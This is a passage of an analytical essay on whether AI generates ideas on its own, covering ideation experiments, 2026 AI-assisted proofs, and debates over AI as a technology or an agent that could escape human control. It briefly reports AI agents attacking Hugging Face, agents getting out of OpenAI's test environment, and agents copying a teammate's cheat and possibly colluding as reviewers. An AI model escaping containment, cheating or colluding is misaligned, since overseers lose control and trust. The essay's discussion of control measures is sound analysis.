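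Studies of the newest models' ideas have often used AI judges instead of people. *InsightPro* (2026) had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 score ideas that Opus 5.5 had generated. For one set, Astra gave an average of 4.07 out of 5 for importance and 3.20 for soundness, while Opus gave 3.39 and 3.80. If two leading models disagree this much about the same ideas, their scores can't show whether the ideas are better than a person's.

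### What "novel" means and who can judge it

These experiments measured different things under similar names.

| Study | What made an idea new or varied | Who or what judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | It differed from earlier research that the reviewer knew | Researchers in the field |
| Gupta and Pruthi | A search found no close match in earlier papers | Experts, then the authors of possible sources |
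| Doshi and Hauser | It struck a reader as novel, original and rare | Members of the public |
| Nguyen and colleagues | It differed from other answers to the same task | An embedding model |

An idea can pass one of these tests and fail another. Someone who reads only six stories may find one about a robot gardener original, even if forty other writers in the experiment had the same idea. Comparing embeddings can also give misleading results, because two proposals that use the same vocabulary may contain different methods, and a reworded copy may appear different from its source.

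Experts often disagree about novelty and quality. In the 2024 experiment, Si and colleagues split the reviewers in half and checked whether both halves rated the same ideas best and worst. The two halves agreed 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. For finished papers at two AI conferences, the equivalent figures were 66% and 72%. Averages over hundreds of reviews can still reveal a difference between groups of ideas, but a single idea's score means little. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) adds that judging novelty properly requires a thorough review of earlier work, which few reviewers have time for. AI judges are faster, but *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) finds their judgments of novelty unstable.

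### Ideas that nobody requested

In all of these experiments, somebody asked for an idea. The experiments are good evidence that language models can produce ideas on request that experts find interesting, and weaker evidence that nobody has had those ideas before or that they work in practice. They don't test whether an AI would notice a problem that nobody had pointed out.

Zhong and colleagues came closest to testing whether AI generates ideas on its own, by telling some agents only that they were researchers in a certain area. These agents mostly chose the same few subjects. In automated research, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote as many proposals as people had published papers, but its proposals covered 36 kinds of task, while the papers covered 200. Assigning each agent a topic raised the number to 125, and also letting agents see earlier proposals raised it to 192. Much of the variety therefore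 came from the assignments, which counts against the claim that AI generates ideas "on its own".

AI agents sometimes have ideas that nobody requested, such as attacking Hugging Face, but nobody has compared these ideas with what people would have thought of in the same position. A fairer test of unrequested ideas would give agents and people the same ordinary job for several months, record every suggestion they volunteered, and have experts judge the suggestions without knowing who made them. The test would also have to count useless suggestions, because an agent that makes a thousand suggestions a day will sometimes be right by luck.

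## Discoveries by modern AI, and what people contributed to them

The strongest evidence that AI can generate ideas comes from mathematics, where a correct proof shows that an idea works, so reviewers don't have to guess. Between May and November 2026, AI systems settled several famous problems. People contributed to all of this work, and how much they contributed depends on who chose the problem, supplied the approach, checked the result and judged that it mattered.

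### Move 37 and AlphaEvolve

Harari credits AlphaGo with a new way of playing Go, which is best known from one move. In March 2016, on move 37 (counting both players' moves) of its second game against the South Korean champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals hardly ever play so early. Some commentators thought the move was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game.

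The program chose moves with two neural networks. An imitation network, trained on about 30 million positions from games between strong players, gave each legal move the probability that a person would play it. A value network, trained on games that AlphaGo had played against itself, estimated the chance of winning from any position. AlphaGo then searched ahead, repeatedly following the move with the highest

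average result so far + c × P / (1 + N)

Here P is the imitation network's probability for the move, N is how often the search has tried it, and c is a constant. The results came from the value network and from quick simulated games. The bonus for humanlike moves shrinks as N grows, so the results matter more. DeepMind found that the imitation network had estimated about a one in 10,000 chance that a person would play move 37, but AlphaGo played it because it scored well in the search.

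AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, applies a similar cycle to computer programs. People supply a starting program and a scoring program. Gemini language models propose changes to the code, the scoring program runs and scores each new version, and the best versions go into later prompts as examples to improve on. Among its results is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The earlier method of the German mathematician Volker Strassen takes 49. In 1969 he showed how to multiply 2 × 2 tables with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and treating a 4 × 4 table as a 2 × 2 table of smaller tables gives 7 × 7 = 49.

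In both cases, people defined success in advance in a way that a machine could measure. The ideas were new, but the machines could search for them only because good candidates scored better than bad ones.

### Many points at the same distance

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with a spacing of one unit gives about 2n pairs, since most points have four neighbours and each pair involves two points.

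A grid can do better if the unit is a longer distance. Since 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², a point well inside a large grid has 16 others at a distance of √65, counting every direction. Shrinking the grid until √65 becomes 1 therefore gives about 8n pairs. Other numbers are sums of two squares in many more ways, and by choosing them well Erdős got

n^(1 + C / log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. As n grows, log log n also grows without limit, though extremely slowly, so the exponent sinks back towards 1. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep it above 1 by a fixed amount.

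On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved this conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, some arrangement of n points has at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The Princeton mathematician Will Sawin soon showed that δ can be 0.014. The gain is tiny for any set of points one could draw, since n^0.014 is only about 25 even for 10¹⁰⁰ points. But δ stays the same as n grows, whereas under the conjecture it would have to shrink towards zero.

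The grid works so well because of the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The different ways of writing 65 as a sum of two squares come from the ways that 5 and 13 factorise in this system. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with larger number systems that have more symmetries and so produce many more differences of length one. It showed that suitable systems exist by using theorems that number theorists knew well but had not expected to apply to distances on a flat surface.

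OpenAI's staff were testing the model, which was not built for mathematics, on a collection of Erdős's problems and had not aimed it at this one in particular. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), one employee ran the model, two others verified the proof, and the paper lists no human authors. Nine outside mathematicians also checked the argument and wrote a shorter version, which appears with their reflections in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). Thomas Bloom gave "a moderated yes" to the question of whether the proof had taught mathematicians anything about the subject, because number theory now seems much more relevant to such questions than anyone had suspected. *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (2026), a paper from the same month by Bloom, Sawin and others, cites the disproof.

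### A counterexample that anyone can check

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns maps that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it magnifies a tiny region around each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map is locally invertible, which means that near any given point, different inputs give different outputs. The conjecture was that such a map is also invertible as a whole, so that no two inputs share an output. In one dimension this is easy to prove, because the map has to be a straight line such as 2x + 3.

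In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago had suggested the problem and that Claude Fable 5 worked on it during the football World Cup final. If u stands for 1 + xy, the map turns (x, y, z) into these three numbers:

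- u³z + y²u(3u + 1)
- y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(3u + 1)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The point (0, 0, −1/4) goes to (−1/4, 0, 0), as one can see at a glance. For the point (1, −3/2, 13/2), both u and 3u + 1 equal −1/2, so the three outputs are

−13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

−3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

That is the same output, and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) gives it too. This map has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send one point back to three places. A longer but routine calculation shows that the determinant is −2 everywhere. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the result with proof-checking software. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions.

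The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), explains why a blind search was very unlikely to find these formulas. For a map of this size, the determinant could have well over a thousand terms that vary from point to point, and all of them have to cancel, but three general polynomials of the same degree have only 360 coefficients to adjust.

Tao then shows that the map comes from a simple operation, multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one. For example,

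(t − 1)(t² − 5t + 6) = t³ − 6t² + 11t − 6 = (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3)

The cubic in the middle could have come from any of three linear factors, t − 1, t − 2 or t − 3, each multiplied by a different quadratic, so three inputs give the same output. But if we know that the linear factor was close to t − 1, and the cubic changes slightly so that its roots are 1.01, 2 and 3, then the linear factor must now be t − 1.01. When we know roughly what the factors were, a slightly changed cubic has only one possible factorization near them, as long as the linear factor shares no root with the quadratic.

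This is almost a counterexample, but it has too many dimensions, and doubling one factor while halving the other leaves the product unchanged. Tao prevents this rescaling by fixing the *resultant*, a standard quantity that is zero when the two factors share a root. He then takes a slice, keeping only the products in which one chosen coefficient equals 1. The remaining pairs of factors form a curved three-dimensional shape inside a five-dimensional space. The conjecture is about ordinary three-dimensional space, so the example works only if polynomial formulas can flatten the shape completely. They can for only one of three kinds of slice, and Tao says he has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation of why.

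The counterexample recombines old ideas. Students learn to factorise polynomials at school, and resultants are much older than the conjecture. But in almost ninety years nobody had noticed that a slice of this familiar operation flattens out, so the counterexample as a whole is new to history. Boden would probably class it as a mixture of combining and exploring, since it changed none of the rules of algebra. Mathematicians reconstructed the mathematical explanation afterwards, so it doesn't show how Claude arrived at the formulas. Tao also used a chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm several calculations for his own account.

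### Ten thousand agents and a dispute over credit

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast weather. Mathematicians did not know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. A real fluid cannot do this, so such a "blow-up" would mean that the equations stop describing the fluid. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute named this question one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars.

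OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's agents proved that blow-up can happen. On 1 September, OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems. They set a new internal model to work on all the problems still open, along with some easier questions. They told some groups of agents to prove that the fluid always stays smooth and others to prove that it can blow up. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and exchange messages within their group.

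About 100 agents then solved one of the easier questions, about blow-up in a fluid without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. The staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, so they moved agents from the other Millennium problems and gave them the new solution. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to collect each group's best insights, and passed them to the other groups. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof about 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

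Nobody at OpenAI supplied the key mathematical step, but the staff did much of what the head of a research group does. They decided which problems to attempt, when to drop them and which findings to share. The agents did not choose to concentrate on Navier–Stokes.

Some of the approach may also have come from people outside the company. The proof uses a smooth outside force on the fluid, which the official problem allows. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years constructing blow-ups with rougher forces. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been extending their work to smooth forces with Alpöge, using several companies' language models. The rumour turned out to be about Buckmaster and Alpöge. Buckmaster says OpenAI turned to this problem after hearing about their unpublished work. Scientific American also reports his allegation that OpenAI's Sébastien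 Bubeck would not say whether the model's training had involved user data, which might have included the pair's private prompts.

OpenAI replies that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release. It says anonymised data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve the model, but it could not rule this out. It also says the two sides' proofs differ significantly, and recognises that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first to prove blow-up for a fluid without viscosity under a smooth force.

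Outsiders cannot determine what was in the training data, but the agents would not have needed private prompts to learn of the approach, because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their papers. Even by OpenAI's account, a rumour about other people's progress prompted the project. Believing that a problem has just been solved helps anyone deciding where to spend millions of dollars.

Many experts had been thinking of a fluid with no outside force, and some felt that OpenAI had used a loophole. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a blow-up without any force, again with a great deal of help from AI. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, calls this result stronger than OpenAI's.

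### The Riemann hypothesis

On the same day Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard formula estimates 78,628, which is 130 too many. If the hypothesis is true, the error for numbers up to x is always less than

√x × ln x / (8π)

once x is above a few thousand. For a million, this limit is about 550. Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs for which it equals zero) determine the errors in the estimate. He suggested that all the zeros that matter lie on one line.

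In August Anthropic reported that an earlier attempt by Claude had not proved the hypothesis but had improved a known result on a related problem about the zeros. Scientific American reports that Claude had 60 subordinate agents vet its approaches and went through 650 ideas that didn't work, while the staff did little more than tell it to "keep going". Claude also offered to write up the result and recommended that a human number theorist check it. People had asked Claude to try the hypothesis, but nobody had requested the result it found.

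Alpöge gave the November proof mathematical direction as well as encouragement. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he says he set them on the path of combining two quite different ideas in a simplified "toy" setting, then guided Claude to the corresponding real situation. From there, he says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He credits Claude with dozens of striking ideas, including how long to make a chain of operations called theta lifts. The proof adapts an older method that relies on counting repeated roots, and the chain takes the place of those roots, which have no obvious equivalent among whole numbers.

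This is unusually specific testimony from the person best placed to give it, although Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, argues that the proof needed extensive guidance from an exceptional mathematician and that current AI could not have found it alone. The failure in August gives this some support. But nobody has reported giving the same model the problem without Alpöge's guidance, and guidance is not always necessary. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a report that most of the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt each.

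The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read. People were still essential to checking it, because a computer can confirm that each step follows but not that the final line expresses what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted the formal statement, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two separate tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly, and several independently written programs accepted every step. The communities certified the proof within a day.

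Understanding the proof is taking longer. On 25 November, a group at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page draft for human readers, written with three AI systems, in which thirteen steps are still taken on trust. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

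### How much of this was the AI's own work

People set every one of these questions, which limits what the results show. But most human mathematicians also work on problems that other people set. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, more than 350 years after Fermat wrote it down, and people still consider the proof his own idea. Some mathematicians, such as Riemann and Erdős, also ask questions that occupy others for a century. That takes a sense of what is worth knowing, and none of the 2026 results described here is evidence that AI has it.

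A more serious limit is that the successes come from a field where it is possible to check answers conclusively. Suppose that each attempt at a problem has a one in 1,000 chance of success. Among 10,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.999^10,000 ≈ 99.995%

Without an automatic checker to identify the 9,990 or so failures, people would have to find about ten good answers among thousands that may look just as convincing. Fields such as politics or business strategy have no such checker, and it may take years to find out that an idea was wrong. In the controlled experiments with research proposals, the AI's early lead disappeared once people tried the ideas, which suggests how much checking matters. Williams raises the possibility that models able to solve the hardest problems in mathematics would still struggle to plan a wedding.

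This limits how far anyone can generalise from the discoveries, but it doesn't make them less original. The checker only accepts or rejects proofs, and doesn't suggest that geometers look at number theory. Not every result depended on checking software, since people read and verified the unit distance proof.

Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, came close to accepting the criticism that AI only recombines what people have already invented. Speaking about the unit distance problem, he said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". The same article reports that several experts would have found a proof of Erdős's conjecture more valuable than a counterexample, because such proofs usually require new insights that apply elsewhere. But the number theorist Arul Shankar,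 one of the nine outside mathematicians, read the model's argument and concluded that AI models can have "original ingenious ideas".

They disagree less than it seems. The unit distance proof used only old tools but connected them in a new way, and mathematicians have always valued new connections highly. In March 2026, before any of these results, Tao said that the Riemann hypothesis was prized partly because solving it would take either a new type of mathematics or a link between areas that nobody had connected. The unit distance proof makes a link of that kind. If recombination doesn't count as generating ideas, neither does much of the best human work. It is harder to say whether AI has also produced a new type of mathematics. The most likely place to find one is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which people will have to understand first.

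The claim that AI generates ideas is therefore well supported in mathematics, but "on its own" describes some of these discoveries much better than others. They differ most in who supplied the approach, as the table shows.

| Discovery | Who chose the problem | Who supplied the approach | Who checked the result | Who judged that it mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move 37 (2016) | DeepMind | AlphaGo, which learned from human games and from playing itself | Nobody had to; AlphaGo won the game | Professional Go players |
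| 48 multiplications (2025) | DeepMind | AlphaEvolve, starting from a program that people supplied | A scoring program that people supplied | Computer scientists, who had studied the problem since 1969 |
| Unit distances (May 2026) | OpenAI's staff, from Erdős's problems | The model | OpenAI's staff and nine outside mathematicians | Mathematicians, since 1946 |
| Jacobian conjecture (July 2026) | Akhil Mathew | Claude Fable 5, which Alpöge was running | Mathematicians and proof-checking software | Mathematicians, since 1939 |
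| Navier–Stokes (September 2026) | OpenAI's staff, after a rumour | The agents, with steering by staff; the influence of other people's work is in dispute | Lean | The Clay Institute, though many experts preferred the version without a force |
| Riemann hypothesis (November 2026) | Alpöge | Alpöge at the start, Claude for much of the rest | Lean and other checkers, using a statement that people had vetted | Mathematicians, since 1859 |

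## Whether agency makes past technologies a poor guide to AI risk

AI agents already make some goal-directed decisions, and models have produced ideas nobody had had before, though nearly always in pursuit of goals people set. Harari thinks this changes how people should judge the danger. In the October 2026 conversation that The Nerve published, he said people usually compare AI with earlier technologies "to downplay its importance, or the danger".

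The comparisons he dislikes usually depend on a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in a group of past cases, called the reference class. People have feared many inventions, from railways to microwave ovens, and none has destroyed humanity or taken power from it. If AI belongs in the same reference class, it probably won't either.

Harari's answer amounts to this argument:

1. Earlier technologies did not escape human control.
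2. They did not escape because people made every decision about their use.
3. AI makes decisions itself.
4. Therefore, the record of earlier technologies is weak evidence about whether AI will escape human control.

### Technologies that did escape

Suleyman points out that the combined effects of technologies have often escaped control. Nobody decided, for example, how much carbon dioxide a century of engines would release. Harari means control over each use of a technology, but people have sometimes lost that too.

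In 1988 an American student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself between computers. He had it check whether a machine already held a copy, so that it would spread quietly. But he feared that administrators would make their machines give a false "yes", so he had the program install itself one time in seven even when the answer was yes. Copies piled up, and the program soon slowed or stopped thousands of machines, perhaps a tenth of the internet. In 1935 Australian scientists imported about a hundred cane toads to eat the beetles damaging sugar cane. The toads did little to control the beetles, and by most estimates there are now more than 200 million toads.

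Morris's program followed fixed rules and could not detect whether it was achieving anything. The toads were only looking for food. Both spread out of control because they multiplied faster than people could remove them. Anyone with the files and enough computing power can copy an AI agent, so these cases are probably better evidence about AI than knives or printing presses are.

### Whether human decisions kept the rest in check

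People have let machines act without human approval for decades. On 6 May 2010, automated trading programs reacting to one another helped drive the main American share index down by about 9%, most of it within minutes. Nobody had time to approve individual trades. People regained control because they had decided in advance when the machines would have to stop. A safeguard at the Chicago exchange stopped trading in an important contract for five seconds, and prices then began to recover.

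Most machines also need people to fuel and repair them. A tank that turned against its crew would stop when its diesel ran out. Software in a data centre also depends on people, because it needs electricity and working chips, but it can move to another data centre if it gets access to one. Most technologies therefore stayed under control only partly because humans made the decisions, and AI weakens some of the other reasons more than others.

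Harari's argument depends on AI making goal-directed decisions, and the better agents do make some. Selecting among options isn't enough, because trading programs do that too, and they are among the past technologies whose record he wants to set aside. A system that adapts can find a way around a limit that would stop a simpler machine, as the agents that got out of OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 did.

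Even if every premise were true, the argument would undermine only one lesson of history. However much AI decides for itself, the record of electricity or the car is still evidence about how people behave, including whether rival companies cut corners on safety, how long factories take to reorganise around a new machine, and how slowly governments respond.

### What happens to the estimate

Suppose that someone wants to estimate the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Let w be the probability that AI belongs with tools and 1 − w the probability that it belongs with something else. If the chance of catastrophe is a for a tool and b for the other class, the estimate is

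w × a + (1 − w) × b

The numbers in this table are invented, with a set at 0.1%.

| Probability that AI belongs with tools (w) | Estimate if b = 1% | Estimate if b = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.19% | 2.09% |
| 50% | 0.55% | 10.05% |
| 10% | 0.91% | 18.01% |

Harari's argument is a reason to lower w, but it doesn't provide a value for b. With w at 50% and b unknown, the estimate could be anywhere from 0.05% to 50.05%. If b were smaller than a, taking AI out of the class of tools would lower the estimate. Showing that AI is not a tool therefore makes the estimate less certain. Showing that the danger is high requires evidence about a second class.

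Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. To reach 10% using this formula and the invented 0.1%, someone who gave AI a 50% chance of belonging with tools would need b to be about 20%, and someone who gave it a 90% chance would need b to be about 99%.

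The figure for tools is also less solid than it looks. No invention has wiped out humanity, but a record of zero disasters does not make the chance zero. A traditional correction, Laplace's rule of succession, estimates the chance of a bad outcome in the next case as

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

where k is the number of bad outcomes in n past cases. With no bad outcomes, a list of 1,000 inventions gives 1/1,002, or about 0.1%. A list of ten technologies as far-reaching as electricity gives 1/12, or about 8%. Historians would also find no past extinctions however dangerous technology had been, because an extinction would have left no historians.

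It is also unclear which inventions to count. Ploughs, blood-sugar monitors and nerve gas are all technologies, but they have little in common except that people made them. People who praise technology's record often leave out weapons, which makes the record look better than it is. A narrower class of technologies would resemble AI more closely, but it would contain fewer cases, so any rate calculated from it would be less precise.

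### Chickens, immigrants and employees

Harari suggests more intelligent species for the second class. He told Ressa that there is "no example of a less intelligent entity controlling a more intelligent one" in history or evolution. He said that chickens don't control humans and that the gap between AI and humans will probably be at least as big.

His general statement is false. Fungi of the genus *Ophiocordyceps*, which have no brain, make infected ants climb plants and clamp their jaws onto leaves or twigs, where the ants die and the fungi release their spores. Babies also control when their parents sleep, and politicians directed the physicists who built the atom bomb.

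In each of these cases, the less intelligent party has a hold over the other that is hard to escape by being clever. The fungus grows through the ant's body, parents love their babies, and governments have money, laws and police. Harari could therefore fall back on the claim that a much less intelligent party loses control unless it has such a hold. Chickens have no hold over humans, but AI companies design AI, train it and own the buildings it runs in. The comparison with chickens therefore leaves out things that might keep people in control.

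The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the comparison for another reason. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, April 2025), they say that intelligence cannot be measured on a single scale across species, and that power, the ability to change one's surroundings, is what matters. Modern people differ little biologically from their distant ancestors but have far more power because of their knowledge and tools.

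*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to their essay, argues that the tools themselves came from intelligence. It also points out that an ability can have many dimensions and still be ranked, since a person is plainly smarter than a mouse. Both sides seem partly right. Human intelligence made modern technology possible, but people needed hundreds of thousands of years to accumulate the knowledge behind it. AI might not face the same delay, because its training text already contains much of that knowledge.

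Harari has also likened AIs to immigrants. The history of migration shows that agency alone is a poor guide to danger. European settlers took most of North America from the people who lived there, but the millions who moved to the United States around 1900 did not take control from its existing citizens. Everyone involved could make reflective choices, so agency can't explain the difference. The settlers had more powerful weapons, brought diseases, and set up their own governments, while the later immigrants joined a state that could tax and police them. Unlike immigrants, AI agents can also be copied, so a company can start thousands of them in an afternoon.

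Employees and officials are a more useful comparison, because institutions have long supervised them and there are many cases to study. Employers can let staff make their own decisions while limiting what each person can access and having other people check the work. Nick Leeson, a trader for the British bank Barings, could hide his losses because he also ran the Singapore office that recorded his trades. The bank collapsed in 1995, after he lost £827 million. Separating the two jobs would have made the fraud much harder, whatever he intended.

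This class is only partly reassuring. Soldiers are also agents under supervision, and about half of the several hundred coup attempts since 1950 succeeded. The danger from human agents varies enormously with what they control, so b has no single value, but we can learn from their record which arrangements keep b low.

AI could weaken some of those arrangements. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two people must approve every payment and each misses 5% of frauds. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 0.25% of frauds (0.05 × 0.05). If the reviewers are instead copies of one AI model that miss the same frauds, 5% get through. AI reviewers might also collude more easily. Human conspirators have to find and persuade one another, at some risk, but Vaid's experiments, in which most agents copied a teammate's successful cheat, suggest that AI agents may need less persuading.

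There may not be one right class for all AI. The linguist Emily Bender (2026) argues that "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, and that it covers unrelated systems, such as those that predict protein shapes, transcribe speech and play Go. A program that predicts protein shapes has much in common with a microscope, while a coding agent may have more in common with an employee. In the formula, w should therefore be high for the protein program and lower for the coding agent.

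### The case for keeping AI among past technologies

The American technology investor Marc Andreessen rejects the idea that AI could turn against anyone. In a 2023 essay quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2023), he calls AI mathematics and code, "built by people, owned by people, used by people, controlled by people". He says that because AI is not alive, it has no goals and doesn't want to kill anyone. Fortune (2023) quotes him as adding that AI will no more come alive than a toaster will.

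The argument is right about who builds and owns AI, but owning AI doesn't guarantee control over it, as OpenAI found in July 2026. A system also doesn't have to be alive to act towards a goal. A chess program isn't alive, but it tries to win by adjusting to every move its opponent makes. Wladawsky-Berger's comparison with a toaster "deciding" to burn down a house also works against the argument, because toasters do start fires without deciding anything.

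Andreessen treats AI as extraordinary when he discusses its benefits, calling it "our alchemy, our Philosopher's Stone" (quoted in Farrell and Shalizi, *AI as Social Technology*, 2026). The ability to pursue a goal in new ways contributes to both AI's benefits and its dangers, so the claim that only the benefits are extraordinary would need an argument.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a much more careful case. They call AI a "normal" technology, but they also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word doesn't mean minor. They describe AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of" and reject the idea that it is an agent in determining its own future.

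Their argument starts with how long inventions take to matter. Researchers develop a method, companies build products with it, people begin to use the products, and organisations slowly rearrange their work. Electricity had little effect on productivity until almost forty years after Thomas Edison's first central power station opened, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and train their workers differently. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned games such as chess within hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than twenty years to develop because mistakes on real roads are too dangerous for them to learn the same way.

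If the effects of AI also come slowly, people will have time to build controls. Narayanan and Kapoor think that requiring a person to approve every action is rarely a good one, because the person either becomes a rubber stamp or makes the system too slow to compete. They prefer a range of other methods:

- auditing systems before and during use
- monitoring that calls in a person when something looks wrong
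- automatic cut-offs like the one on the Chicago exchange
- designs that let people reverse an action
- *least privilege*, the security rule that each worker or program gets only the access its job requires.

They also describe the feared loss of control as happening in two steps. Greater capability gives AI systems more power, and greater power lets them escape control. People who worry about superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) tend to assume that capable systems will become powerful, so they focus on *alignment*, making the systems' aims match human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead stop capable systems from gaining too much power. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they write that controlling AI without alignment does not seem particularly hard and needs no scientific breakthrough.

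Narayanan and Kapoor also use history to answer worries about reckless competition. Steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies all neglected safety until regulation made them pay for the results. Among developers of self-driving cars, Waymo had a reputation for caution and did well, while Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit had worse safety records and failed. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that social media went differently, partly because harm is so hard to trace to a company's feed. The dispute about Facebook's part in the violence in Myanmar illustrates this difficulty.

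Their essay leaves out military AI, which they say needs a separate analysis. This is a large omission in a reply to Harari, because weapons that pick their own targets are among his main examples. An army at war may also be unwilling to wait twenty years for evidence that a system works.

Their position in November 2026 puts more weight on how much AI may change society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They still think people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. For example, they want to study how to make clinical trials faster, because even if AI speeds up drug discovery, new drugs will still have to go through trials that take years. They consider *resilience*, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence.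 Much of this advice would make sense even if Harari is right about agency, because backups and limited access help against intruders, whether they are criminals or AI agents.

Kapoor and colleagues also take seriously the possibility of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI automates research on AI itself. They tested whether leading agents could do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. But in the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor had conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. That possibility is no longer remote, because Anthropic estimates that Claude already leads a sizeable share of the company's research under human supervision.

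### How well the case holds up

*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that organisations may adopt AI slowly, but says this would show more about the organisations than about AI. A change can be slow and still differ in kind from any before it. The essay also objects to arguing from continuity. Many predictions of upheaval have been wrong, but if that were enough to dismiss the next one, we would have to rule out any change ever being bigger than those before it.

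The failed predictions still deserve some weight. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe how the historian Henry Adams studied the growth of coal extraction in the early twentieth century and concluded that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. They argue that people who consider a transformation inevitable carry a heavy burden of argument. They think the two sides disagree mostly about how history works, which technical knowledge of AI cannot settle. But engineers can test some of the disputed points, such as whether an agent can get around a particular restriction.

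Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that we cannot meaningfully call AI more intelligent than a person using AI. The 2026 reply objects that this is true by construction, because any improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in the team of person and AI. Chess shows how the person can stop contributing. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, world champion Garry Kasparov promoted human-computer teams, which he claimed could beat the strongest computers. According to the reply, the human in these teams became useless in about 2013.

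Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a human adds little to an AI at chess, but they think this is because chess rewards fast calculation, which most real work does not. Mathematics is a difficult case for them, since proving a theorem doesn't require fast reactions and AI has now settled problems that people had worked on for decades. Mathematics may still differ from most real work, because a computer can check the answers.

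They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both predictions bear directly on whether people can control AI. If they are wrong about persuasion, controls that depend on a person saying no will be weaker than they look. The 2026 reply cites an experiment in which GPT-4, given personal details about its opponents, was usually more persuasive than humans in debates, and a projection that language models will match the best human forecasters by mid-2027. This evidence does not yet refute either prediction, because someone who changes their mind in a debate gives up very little, and the projection is only that models will match the best forecasters, not beat them.

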